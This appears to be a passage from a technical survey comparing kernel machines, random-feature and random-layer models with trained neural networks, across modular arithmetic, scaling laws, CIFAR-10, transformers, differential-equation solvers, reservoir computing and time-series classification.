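Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy, long after a model has fitted its training examples perfectly. Researchers first saw it in transformers that learned arithmetic modulo a prime, and many thought it was specific to neural networks or gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues then found it in RFMs. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) repeated the experiment for numbers modulo 61 in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, training an RFM on a random half of the 3,721 pairs (a, b). The RFM fitted these from the first solve and eventually got every held-out pair right, as trained networks do.

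The matrix M explains how. The input is two lists of 61 numbers, each with a single 1 that marks the value of a or b. Over the rounds, M develops circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Circulant matrices act separately on waves of different frequencies. A wave's value at a times its value at b equals its value at a + b, so waves are natural features for modular addition. Replacing M with a random circulant matrix seems to be enough, without any rounds.

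The loop can also fail completely. Tomàs and colleagues held out the 61 pairs (a, a) and trained on the other 3,660. Test accuracy was 0%, worse than guessing. When they moved one randomly chosen training pair to the test set, a Gaussian-kernel RFM reached 98%. A quadratic kernel needed about 200 removals to reach 91%. Removing pairs together with their mirror images, such as (a, b) and (b, a), didn't help, however many they removed.

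Part of the reason is that every training pair that shares a number with (a, a) has a different sum, so similarity to the training examples favors wrong answers. The loop also can't break the symmetry by itself, because it starts from the identity matrix and applies formulas that treat mirror images alike. If the training set is symmetric, M stays symmetric in every round. Random starting weights would break the symmetry, but the experiments don't test whether that alone would be enough.

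### Wrong labels and missing examples

In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found a larger weakness by corrupting the training labels. On arithmetic modulo 61 with up to 32% wrong labels, trained networks kept their test accuracy above 80%, while the RFM's accuracy fell sharply. At 32%, the gap between them was 68 percentage points.

The RFM's features appear to be at fault. A Laplace kernel applied to the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, and random circulant features also did much better than the RFM's. A probable cause is that the RFM's solve used almost no penalty, so it fit the wrong labels too, and the AGOP then included the slopes needed to fit them.

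Pasternak's repair replaces the labels y with K_M(X, X)⁻¹y before the solve. This magnifies the patterns in the labels that the kernel is least able to express, and Pasternak argues that it lets the classes share information. The new M is an average over recent rounds, weighted toward those with low training loss. On noisy labels, the repair closed 64% of the gap to networks on average. However, it also used a ridge penalty 1,000 times as large as the original's, so part of the gain may come from the penalty. Pasternak also reported the best test accuracy that each model reached at any point, which inflates every model's score.

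Repeated examples gave RFMs almost no benefit. When Pasternak drew the training set with replacement, RFM accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of different examples, while neural networks lost little accuracy. The repair made RFM accuracy rise faster, but the increase was still almost linear.

### How much data the linear version needs

Every round reuses the same examples, so errors in M could build up. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, rule this out for a linear predictor f(x) = ABx. Starting from B = I, the method fits A by ridge regression with penalty λ, sets F = AB, and updates

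B ← (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4)

A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so FᵀF is exactly its AGOP. The small constant ε keeps B invertible. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the first fit keeps 91% of every correlation between inputs and labels, whether real or accidental. After one update, the fit keeps 90% along a direction with a true strength of 1 and only 9% along an irrelevant direction.

They proved that, with high probability, B stays at every round within order √(d/n) of the matrix that unlimited data would give, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes a million examples. The theorem requires inputs with no preferred direction and few extreme values, and a target that is a noisy linear function of low rank. It doesn't cover the nonlinear kernels behind the results on tabular data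 and modular arithmetic.

### Whether the loop counts as training

The loop alternates exact solves with a formula for the features, so it counts as building without gradient descent under the rule given at the start, but it is still a form of optimisation. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues show that the linear version is iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method. The linear version converges to the unique minimum of the squared error plus a smoothed sum of the singular values of F, the same kind of penalty used to recover low-rank tables. That objective is convex, so any suitable solver, including gradient descent, would reach the same F. For nonlinear kernels, Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that the usual update approximately minimises the error plus a penalty on the weights, but nobody has proved that it converges to the best M.

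For datasets of up to 130,000 examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues solved for α with EigenPro, a form of gradient descent with a correction that speeds up convergence in the slow directions. This problem is also convex, so solving it iteratively saves memory and time without affecting which features the machine learns.

The number of rounds matters more. Running ten rounds on tabular data is close to applying a formula a few times. On modular addition, Boix-Adsera and colleagues used 75 rounds, and no short expression gives the resulting matrix M from the data. Someone who knows the task is modular addition can draw a random circulant matrix instead of learning M, but for a table of house prices the useful directions have to come from the data.

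## How the gap on real data changes with scale

Kernel machines can match trained networks on tables with up to a few hundred thousand rows. Image and text datasets are larger, and a method that wins with 1,000 examples may lose with a million. Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples, the number of weights or the compute, so which method wins at large scale depends on the exponent.

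### Why the error follows a power law

A kernel has eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, and the target is a sum c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …. Ridge regression with this kernel learns the eigenfunctions roughly in order of decreasing eigenvalue. With n examples, correct labels and a very small penalty, it recovers about the first n of them, so the test error is about cₙ₊₁² + cₙ₊₂² + ….

Suppose that μᵢ falls as i^(−α) and that the sum of the squared coefficients beyond the i-th falls as i^(−αβ), where β measures how well the target suits the kernel. The test error then falls as n^(−αβ) if β is at most 2, and as n^(−2α) if β is larger. With m random features instead of the exact kernel, the smaller of m and n replaces n. Dandi and colleagues attribute this pattern to several earlier analyses. Adding only width or only data therefore eventually stops helping, while adding both lets the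 error keep falling with the same exponent.

The same two numbers determine how fast the error falls during training in the kernel regime. Gradient descent learns eᵢ at a speed proportional to μᵢ, so by time t it has learned about the first t^(1/α) eigenfunctions, and the remaining error is of order t^(−β). The target's squared norm, the sum of cᵢ²/μᵢ, is finite if β is above 1 and infinite if β is below 1, so β = 1 is the boundary of the kernel's function class, the RKHS.

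### A jump and a kink

For a ReLU network with biases whose inputs lie on a circle, the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel are waves, and the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency k falls as k^(−2), so α = 2.

A function with a jump has Fourier amplitudes proportional to 1/k at frequency k. The sum of their squares beyond frequency k falls as 1/k, so αβ = 1 and β = ½. A continuous function with a kink has amplitudes proportional to 1/k², so the sum falls as 1/k³, which gives αβ = 3 and β = 3/2. Of these two functions, only the continuous one is in the RKHS.

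The error should therefore fall as 1/n for the jump and as 1/n³ for the kink. Simple geometry gives the same rates. With n evenly spaced examples, the jump can lie anywhere in a gap of width proportional to 1/n. The predictor is wrong by a constant amount in part of that gap, so its mean squared error is of order 1/n. Near a kink, the predictor is wrong by only about 1/n over a gap of the same width, so the squared error of about 1/n² contributes only about 1/n³ to the mean. No other method can locate the jump more precisely from the same examples. In this case, learned features can't improve the exponent of n, but they can still reduce training time and compute.

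### When feature learning changes the exponent

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) built a model simple enough to solve. It starts from the N random features of a finite network, expressed in the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width kernel. Gradient descent trains the output weights together with a matrix that recombines the features. The parameter γ sets how fast the matrix is trained, and γ = 0 gives the kernel regime. The matrix can strengthen, weaken and mix the N starting features but can't create new ones. Without that restriction, a model with a single feature could fit any target, and width wouldn't matter.

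Suppose that the error falls as t^(−χ). A target with infinite norm forces the weights to keep growing, and when both layers train, the growth of each layer enlarges the gradients of the other. The kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so the model learns eᵢ once μᵢ·t^(2−χ), rather than μᵢ·t, reaches about 1. That leaves an error of order t^(−β(2−χ)). Since the error also falls as t^(−χ), the two exponents must be equal:

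χ = β(2 − χ), so χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For β below 1, this exponent is larger than β, and for very hard targets it is nearly twice as large. For β above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent is β again, although feature learning can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

Extra width helps equally in both regimes, because the error of a fully trained model of size N falls as N^(−αβ) with or without feature learning, for β up to 2. Compute in this model is C = N·t, so the best split between size and training time depends on the regime. For the jump, time should grow as N² in the kernel regime and as N^1.5 with feature learning. The table gives the resulting exponents and adds the exact solve, with its n³ operations:

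| How the error falls with | Jump | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, exact solve | n^(−1) | n^(−3) |
| Training time, kernel regime | t^(−1/2) | t^(−3/2) |
| Training time, feature learning | t^(−2/3) | t^(−3/2) |
| Compute, kernel regime | C^(−1/3) | C^(−3/4) |
| Compute, feature learning | C^(−2/5) | C^(−3/4) |
| Compute, exact solve | C^(−1/3) | C^(−1) |

Cutting the error on the jump to a tenth of its value takes 1,000 times as much compute with fixed features and 316 times as much with learned ones. On the kink, the exact solve improves fastest. The last row is for noise-free labels and enough memory to hold the table of n² scores. With noisy labels, the best possible exponent for the number of examples drops to αβ/(αβ + 1), which is ½ for the jump and ¾ for the kink.

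### Tests of the theory

Bordelon and colleagues trained networks of depth 4 and width 512 on functions on the circle, and varied β by changing either the target or the activation function. The error fell at the predicted rate in each case. They also trained networks on a million artificial images of handwritten digits, and the improved exponent described the results well. On CIFAR-5M, a set of several million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10, a convolutional network followed the prediction at first and then improved faster than the theory allows, probably because a real network can develop features that are not combinations of its starting ones.

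The theory matters for real data only if real targets lie outside the RKHS. Bordelon and colleagues cite measurements that put β below 1 for image datasets, which would place those targets outside it, so they expect the kernel regime to describe poorly how trained networks scale. The theory covers squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, but engineers mostly use cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimisers.

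Two other papers derive power laws in different ways. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a linear model learns features whose frequencies and importance follow power laws with exponents a and b, and its error falls with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a, which is the kernel-regime β in other notation. When the model is too narrow to give each feature its own dimension, as language models seem to be, the features mix and the exponent no longer follows from the spectrum. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) considers networks with very small initial weights, which learn each feature in a sudden step. If the growth rates and sizes of the features follow power laws, these steps add up to a smooth power law with a predictable exponent.

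*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared random-feature and feature-learning networks at equal compute. The random-feature networks followed the predicted laws, but their error was higher than the best error the feature-learning networks reached.

### CIFAR-10 from ten images to a million

Most direct comparisons of kernels and networks on images date from 2019 to 2023 and use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. By then, networks pretrained on far larger image collections had already reached about 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these comparisons show the difference between the methods, not the best available accuracy.

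Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their exact tangent kernels in 2019. The networks had 1,024 channels and were trained with squared error, without augmentation (altered copies of the training images), batch normalisation or weight decay. With 11 layers and averaging over all image positions, test accuracy was 77.4% for the kernel and 82.9% for the trained network. The kernel was more accurate in shallow networks, reaching 70.5% with three layers, compared with 63.8% for the trained network.

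Depth helped the trained networks more than the kernels. Without the averaging step, the network's accuracy rose from 60.0% at three layers to 75.6% at 21, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%. The theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts that architectures rank the same way in the kernel regime as when they learn features, so a quick kernel test could help choose an architecture. Here, the six-layer kernel was more accurate than the 21-layer one, but the order reversed when the networks were trained. The prediction concerns exponents rather than accuracy at one dataset size, so these results don't strictly refute it, but they are a reason for caution.

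*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34, a standard trained network, on 10 to 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10. The kernel was ahead on these small training sets by up to 3.4 points, but ResNet-34 could do better at 1,280 images.

The largest kernel experiment in this line is *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. It expanded the 50,000 training images twentyfold with flips, crops and colour changes, and fitted a kernel modelled on a ten-layer convolutional network to all million of them. The table combines these results:

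| Training images | Kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| 320 | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| 640 | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| 50,000 | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| 50,000 with augmentation | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The trained network does worse than the kernel with up to 640 images and better with the full dataset. With the full dataset, the kernel made 1.3 times as many errors as the network without augmentation and 2.2 times as many with it. The architectures differ between rows, so the table isn't a single learning curve.

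### Why the training recipe matters

Lee and colleagues (2020) showed how much the result of such a comparison depends on how the network is trained. They tested three architectures on CIFAR-10. The plain recipe used a small learning rate and no weight decay, as the infinite-width theory assumes. The full recipe used a larger learning rate and added augmentation, weight decay and early stopping. For the kernels, they whitened the images (removed correlations between pixels) and averaged 32 to 50 predictors, each fitted to a differently altered copy of the data.

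| Architecture | Plain kernel | Plain network | Kernel, full recipe | Network, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no averaging | 66.8% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with averaging | 78.0% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

In the plain setting, kernels outperformed the networks for two of the three architectures. Part of their lead over fully connected networks came from the networks' random starting output. Subtracting that output raised the networks' accuracy from 47.8% to 53.2%, and averaging 64 networks with different starting weights raised it to about 58%, close to the kernel's.

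With the full recipe, which takes them out of the kernel regime, the networks did best in every row. The largest improvement, almost 25 points, came from the convolutional network without averaging. In the infinite-width limit, this architecture gains nothing from applying the same filters to every part of the image. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network can benefit from this only far from the kernel regime.

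The NNGP kernel usually did better than the tangent kernel, so training the hidden weights brought little or no benefit at infinite width. The NNGP kernel also needed only about half the memory and compute.

### Kernels on millions of examples

Kernels' test error falls as a power law as the training set grows. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* fitted three neural kernels to up to five million images from CIFAR-5M. After the first 100 or so examples, the power law held over four to five orders of magnitude of data. More elaborate kernels had larger exponents, so a better architecture improves scaling even when the kernel is fixed. With 1.6 million images, the best kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on new images of the same kind, compared with 89.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5M. However, ResNet-18 has a different architecture from the one behind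 the kernel and is probably not the strongest trained network to compare against.

Approximations that needed less computation lost much of this accuracy. The same study replaced the full table of scores with low-rank versions built from up to 50,000 examples, about the largest system one standard CPU could solve. The low-rank versions became more accurate as they grew, but were still considerably less accurate than the full solve.

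On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, the best kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Networks trained without augmentation did about as well, with ResNet-18 at 43.1% and a newer architecture at 45.4%. Computing the kernel for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 took around 300 GPU-hours. Full ImageNet has 1.2 million images, which makes 400 times as many pairs, and at its usual higher resolution each pair takes 2,401 times as much computation. Its kernel would therefore take about 290 million GPU-hours, or roughly 33,000 years on one of those GPUs.

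The kernels did better on scientific data of moderate size. When predicting how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy, they beat the best reported method on three of six data splits and lost on the other three. On about 400,000 molecules with laboratory measurements, a kernel built from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two standard trained graph networks. The best result at the time without extra data was 0.301.

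### Random transformers

Language models are built from transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers, several layers transform these lists, and an output layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. Each layer in between contains attention, which collects information from earlier positions for each position, and an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each position separately.

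Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left all the layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. They used four tasks: addition modulo 199, finding the value paired with a marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. All models had two layers, and the table gives test accuracy:

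| Task | All weights trained, width 1,024 | All weights trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 67.5% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

Random layers were enough for all four tasks if the model was wide and the embeddings could adapt. At width 16, the same method scored 1.3% on modular addition. The last column is the fairest test of a training-free construction, because everything before the output layer stays random. This setup did no better than guessing on modular addition, although it fitted 48% of the training examples.

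The trained embeddings steer the computation into a few dimensions in which the random layers already do something useful, which works for tasks that need few dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas used random transformers to imitate another transformer, the error rose sharply as they widened that transformer from 12 to 32 dimensions. Random layers were also poor at storing arbitrary facts. In a test with 262,144 random associations, a fully trained model of width 128 recalled 81% and a model with random layers recalled 5%.

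Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* that transformers' accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two random layers to 24% with eight. As depth increases, standard random layers make the representations of different tokens more alike, until they are almost indistinguishable.

How well frozen random layers work depends heavily on the task. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) found that a transformer with frozen random attention layers could learn to compute the XOR of two strings of bits. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), six frozen random layers of width 5,376 stayed at chance for 50,000 training steps on Rule 90, in which each cell of a row becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. On copying and addition, the same layers learned something but performed much worse than frozen layers from the pretrained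 language model Gemma. Because the Gemma layers were also frozen, their advantage came from their earlier training by gradient descent.

### Text

Zhong and Andreas also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured the average negative log probability the models gave to the correct next token. Fully trained transformers reached 1.35, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. A random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64, equivalent to choosing among 14. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together, and going from two layers to four didn't help.

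A fully trained transformer of width 32 did about as well as the random one of width 512. At 16 times the width, the random model's layers had about 256 times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. The random model also needed about 10 million trained weights in its embeddings and output layer, compared with 0.7 million in the entire small model.

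Freezing less of the model gives much better results. Attention decides how much each earlier position matters by comparing a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier one. Dong and colleagues froze only the weights that compute queries and keys and trained everything else. In another variant, they froze the MLPs. In a third, called MixiT, they replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that doesn't depend on the text. Lower is better in the last two rows, which use the same measure as the TinyStories results:

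| Task | All weights trained | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Random queries and keys still work because training changes the inputs they are computed from, so the attention pattern can adapt to the text. Dong and colleagues prove that even one such layer, with enough attention heads, can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each position depends only on earlier ones. With fixed mixing, the pattern can't adapt, and the model fails at looking things up. It still matches a trained transformer on addition, balanced parentheses and classifying restaurant reviews as positive or negative, where looking things up matters less.

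The good result for random queries and keys came from models with few frozen weights. In the model that Dong and colleagues used to measure memory, the queries and keys held about 8% of the weights, and gradient descent trained the rest. Freezing the MLPs instead, which held about half of the weights, cut recall of random associations from 100% to 19%.

None of the random-weight models in these experiments comes close to a fully trained language model of the same size unless gradient descent sets most of its weights. Even Zhong and Andreas's random transformer has embeddings trained by gradient descent, and the version in which only the output layer could change failed on arithmetic, a far simpler task than modeling text. A language model's weights can also be computed from corpus statistics without gradient descent, but those weights come from the text itself instead of a random draw.

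## Scientific computing and time series, where random hidden layers compete with training

Random layers do poorly on text, but they compete strongly with trained networks at solving differential equations, forecasting physical systems and classifying short signals.

### A differential equation as one least-squares problem

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rates of change. Poisson's equation in one dimension, with a value fixed at each end, is a simple case:

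−u″(x) = 2 for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

The exact solution is u(x) = x(1 − x). To find it with random features, we write the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed units. Mathematicians call such a trial form an ansatz:

u(x) = a₁sin(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘsin(wₘx + bₘ)

Differentiating sin(wx + b) twice gives −w²sin(wx + b), so at any point x the equation becomes

a₁w₁²sin(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘwₘ²sin(wₘx + bₘ) = 2

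This is linear in the output weights. Each chosen point inside the interval adds one row to a linear system, and each end adds a row for its boundary condition. The known right-hand sides take the place of labels.

Suppose the random draw gives the units sin(x + 0.5), sin(2x + 4), sin(3x + 1) and sin(1.5x + 2), and we impose the equation at ¼ and ¾:

| Condition | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Right-hand side |
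|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(0) | 0.479 | −0.757 | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0 |
| u(1) | 0.997 | −0.279 | −0.757 | −0.351 | 0 |
| −u″(¼) | 0.682 | −3.910 | 8.856 | 1.561 | 2 |
| −u″(¾) | 0.949 | −2.822 | −0.974 | 0.037 | 2 |

The solution is −0.421, −0.844, −0.035 and −0.448. It gives u(½) = 0.263, compared with the exact value of 0.25.

Practical solvers use more points than features, so they compute a least-squares fit. *FastLSQ* (Sulc, 2026) used 1,500 sine features, 10,000 interior points and 2,000 boundary points, and usually multiplied the boundary rows by 100 to make the fit match the boundary conditions more closely. Differentiating a sine repeatedly produces only scaled sines and cosines, so one rule gives the table entries for linear equations of any order.

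### Comparison with physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) also represents the solution as a network and tests it at sampled points. Gradient descent adjusts all its weights to reduce the squared violations of the equation and its boundary conditions. The table gives Sulc's results on three linear equations, with errors relative to the size of the solution:

| Equation | Random features: error | Time | PINN: error | Time |
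|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 5 dimensions | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.07 s | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,780 s |
| Wave, 1 dimension | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 s | 9.8 × 10⁻² | 272 s |
| Heat, 5 dimensions | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 s | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,910 s |

The PINN figures come from an earlier benchmark of 11 variants. They combine the lowest error with the shortest time, which may belong to different variants. The times for random features exclude the search for a good bandwidth (the standard deviation of the hidden weights, which sets how fast the features oscillate). Sulc tried nine bandwidths three times each, and including those runs would raise the time from 0.07 seconds to about 2 seconds.

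Random features are precise largely because the solve is exact. Gradient descent is slow to learn rapid oscillations, as in the kernel regime, and derivatives in the loss slow it further by adding steep and shallow directions. A linear solve handles all directions at once, until rounding errors limit its accuracy.

A comparison in *Fast training of accurate physics-informed neural networks without gradient descent* (Datar, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. On Burgers' equation, the paper's fixed-feature method reached an error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in 5 seconds on a CPU. A PINN trained with Adam and then a second-order optimiser, which also uses the curvature of the error, reached a lower error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ but took 2,812 seconds on a GPU. Trained networks can therefore represent the solution to high precision, and the difficulty is finding the weights.

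Solving for the output weights exactly doesn't guarantee an accurate result. In Liao (2025), *Solving Partial Differential Equations with Random Feature Models*, the one-step solve of an advection–diffusion equation took 0.21 seconds, but its mean squared error was 0.034, about 70 times that of a PINN trained for 31 seconds. Gradient descent on the output weights of the same kind of random features matched the PINN, so the features were good enough. The error more likely came from how the least-squares problem weighted the equation against the boundary and initial conditions.

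PINNs are also a weak baseline in one or two dimensions, where conventional solvers work well. For a pattern moving at constant speed, a mesh-based method was ten times as fast as Datar and colleagues' method and about 70 times as accurate.

### Nonlinear equations, moving waves and many dimensions

A nonlinear term such as u³ makes the system nonlinear in the output weights. Newton's method replaces it with a series of linear ones. For −u″ + u³ = f, each round takes the current u and solves

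−δ″ + 3u²δ = f + u″ − u³

for a correction δ, again by least squares. Sulc's solver needed 30 to 48 rounds and 4 to 9 seconds, and its errors on five nonlinear equations lay between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. On Burgers' equation with low viscosity the rounds diverged unless the solver first handled higher viscosities and reused each answer as the next starting point. The hidden weights never change.

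Time causes a different problem. A pattern moving at speed 40 oscillates 40 times as fast in time as in space, and random features that take time as an ordinary input failed at that speed in the tests of Datar and colleagues. So did a PINN trained with Adam. Their own method uses features of position only and lets the output weights vary:

u(x, t) = c₁(t)φ₁(x) + … + cₘ(t)φₘ(x)

Substituting this into the equation and solving by least squares gives the rate of change of each cⱼ, which a standard numerical integrator uses to advance the cⱼ through time. Relative errors stayed below 10⁻⁴ at speeds up to 10,000.

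In 100 dimensions, a grid with only two points per axis has more than 10³⁰ points, which rules out mesh methods. Random features need only a sample of points. On a 100-dimensional heat equation, Datar and colleagues reached an error of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in 0.13 seconds, while the best PINN reached 5 × 10⁻³ after 26 seconds on a GPU.

This is consistent with Barron's m^(−2/d) barrier, which applies to the worst function in a large class. Test solutions in high dimensions tend to be much simpler. Liao's eight-dimensional solution depends only on the average of the inputs. In a five-dimensional problem from Datar and colleagues, the solution varies in only two directions, and they used the slopes of the known starting state to align the hidden weights with those directions. Their network reached an error of 0.01 in 0.05 seconds, while a PINN reached 0.03 in 183 seconds.

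Random hidden layers have more trouble with solutions that change sharply. To test random sine features separately from equation solving, Sulc fitted them directly to the known solutions of seven nonlinear equations. The relative error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a smooth fluid flow, 1.3 × 10⁻³ for a shock and 17% for a soliton, a narrow travelling pulse. No solver that keeps those features can do much better on the soliton. Datar and colleagues handled the shock in Burgers' equation by redrawing the hidden weights with SWIM as the solution evolved. *Physics informed learning of orthogonal features* (2026) instead pretrains the features on the equation itself, which gives up part of the saving from not training them.

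### Reservoir computing

Forecasting a system from measurements requires a memory of earlier ones. Recurrent networks provide it by feeding the hidden units back into themselves at every time step. Reservoir computing, which dates from the early 2000s, keeps the recurrent part fixed and random:

r_{t+1} = tanh(Ar_t + Wx_t)

Here x_t is the measurement at time t, r_t lists the values of the hidden units, and A and W are fixed random matrices. Ridge regression finds output weights that predict x_{t+1} from r_{t+1}. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as the next input.

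The fixed part works as a memory because each unit blends past inputs differently. Without the tanh, a unit that keeps half of its value at each step holds x_t + 0.5x_{t−1} + 0.25x_{t−2} + …, and one that keeps a quarter holds x_t + 0.25x_{t−1} + 0.06x_{t−2} + …. Four times their difference is x_{t−1} + 0.75x_{t−2} + …, which does not contain the latest input. Output weights can combine many such units to pick out the past inputs that matter. Engineers usually scale A so that old inputs fade.

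In 2004, Jaeger and Haas reported forecasts of a chaotic series that were 2,400 times as accurate as those from earlier techniques. Pathak, Ott and colleagues later predicted a chaotic model of flame fronts for about eight Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Chaos also makes gradient descent through time difficult. Čukarska and colleagues proved that when neural ODEs, networks trained to give a system's rate of change, learn from chaotic data, the gradient grows exponentially with the length of the training series. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection whose errors grow at a rate of about 0.9 per unit of time, the gradient grows by a factor of roughly 66 million over 20 units. A reservoir avoids this because solving for its output weights doesn't require differentiating through time. Chaos still limits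 its forecasts, because an error of one part in a million in the Lorenz system grows to full size in about 15 units of time, whatever the forecasting method.

The tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) cites studies in which reservoirs matched or beat trained recurrent networks and transformers on a range of forecasting tasks. It adds that results can depend heavily on settings that are often hard to choose, such as the scaling of the random weights. Randomness may not be important, since *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) finds that simple reservoirs with no random weights do better than random ones.

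### Koopman generators with sampled features

A nonlinear system can become linear if one follows suitable functions of its state instead of the state itself. Take the system

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = x² − y

The second equation is nonlinear in x, but x² changes at the rate −2x², so x, y and x² together obey linear equations. The Koopman generator is the linear rule that gives the rate of change of every function of the state. Most systems need infinitely many functions to be described exactly, so in practice one picks a finite set, called a dictionary, and estimates the rule by regressing the functions' rates of change on their values. A second least-squares fit recovers the state from the functions.

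The quality of the forecast depends on the dictionary. Čukarska and colleagues sampled hidden units from the measured states with a variant of SWIM. They compared this with normally distributed random weights, a dictionary network trained with Adam, and polynomials:

| System | Sampled from data | Normal weights | Trained with Adam | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
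| Lorenz system | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.15 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Flow past a cylinder | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

On the Van der Pol oscillator, sampling took 0.8 seconds and training with Adam took 91 seconds. The gap on the Lorenz system is large, but the sampled dictionary had 131 functions and the trained one had 19. Fixed polynomials did as well with 34 functions because polynomials suit these systems, so neither sampling nor training is needed if that is known in advance.

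### Random filters for time series

Time-series classification assigns a label to a whole sequence, such as a recording of a heartbeat or of a phone's movement. ROCKET, which Dempster, Petitjean and Webb published in 2020, slides random filters along the series. Each filter is a short list of weights, and at each position ROCKET multiplies the nearby values by these weights and adds up the products. These filters are called kernels in the ROCKET literature, but they aren't similarity scores.

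For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) applied to the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 gives −3, 6, −3 and 0. Applied to the steady rise 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, it gives only zeros. ROCKET keeps two numbers from each filter's output, the maximum and the proportion of positive values. These are 6 and ¼ for the first series, and 0 and 0 for the second. According to *Data-Efficient Spectral Classification of Hyperspectral Data Using MiniROCKET and HDC-MiniROCKET* (2025), 10,000 filters of varying length, spacing and bias produce 20,000 features. A linear classifier then uses these features to classify the series.

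According to *The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025), the method took under two hours to train on 85 datasets, while HIVE-COTE, a large ensemble of classifiers, took more than 11 days. *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (2026) describes three successors that changed the features. MiniRocket replaces the random filters with an almost deterministic set, MultiRocket adds more summaries and the differences between successive values, and Hydra puts filters into groups and records which one in each group responds most strongly.

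The usual test is the UCR archive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, ranked 21 methods by accuracy on each of 128 datasets and averaged the ranks, so lower is better:

| Method | Source of the features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| UniShape with retrieval | Pretrained and fine-tuned, plus fixed filters | 3.01 |
| UniShape | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 4.47 |
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Ensemble of several kinds of classifier | 5.16 |
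| MultiRocket with Hydra | Fixed filters | 6.27 |
| ROCKET | Random filters | 7.62 |
| SoftShape | Trained from scratch | 9.20 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | Trained from scratch | 18.19 |

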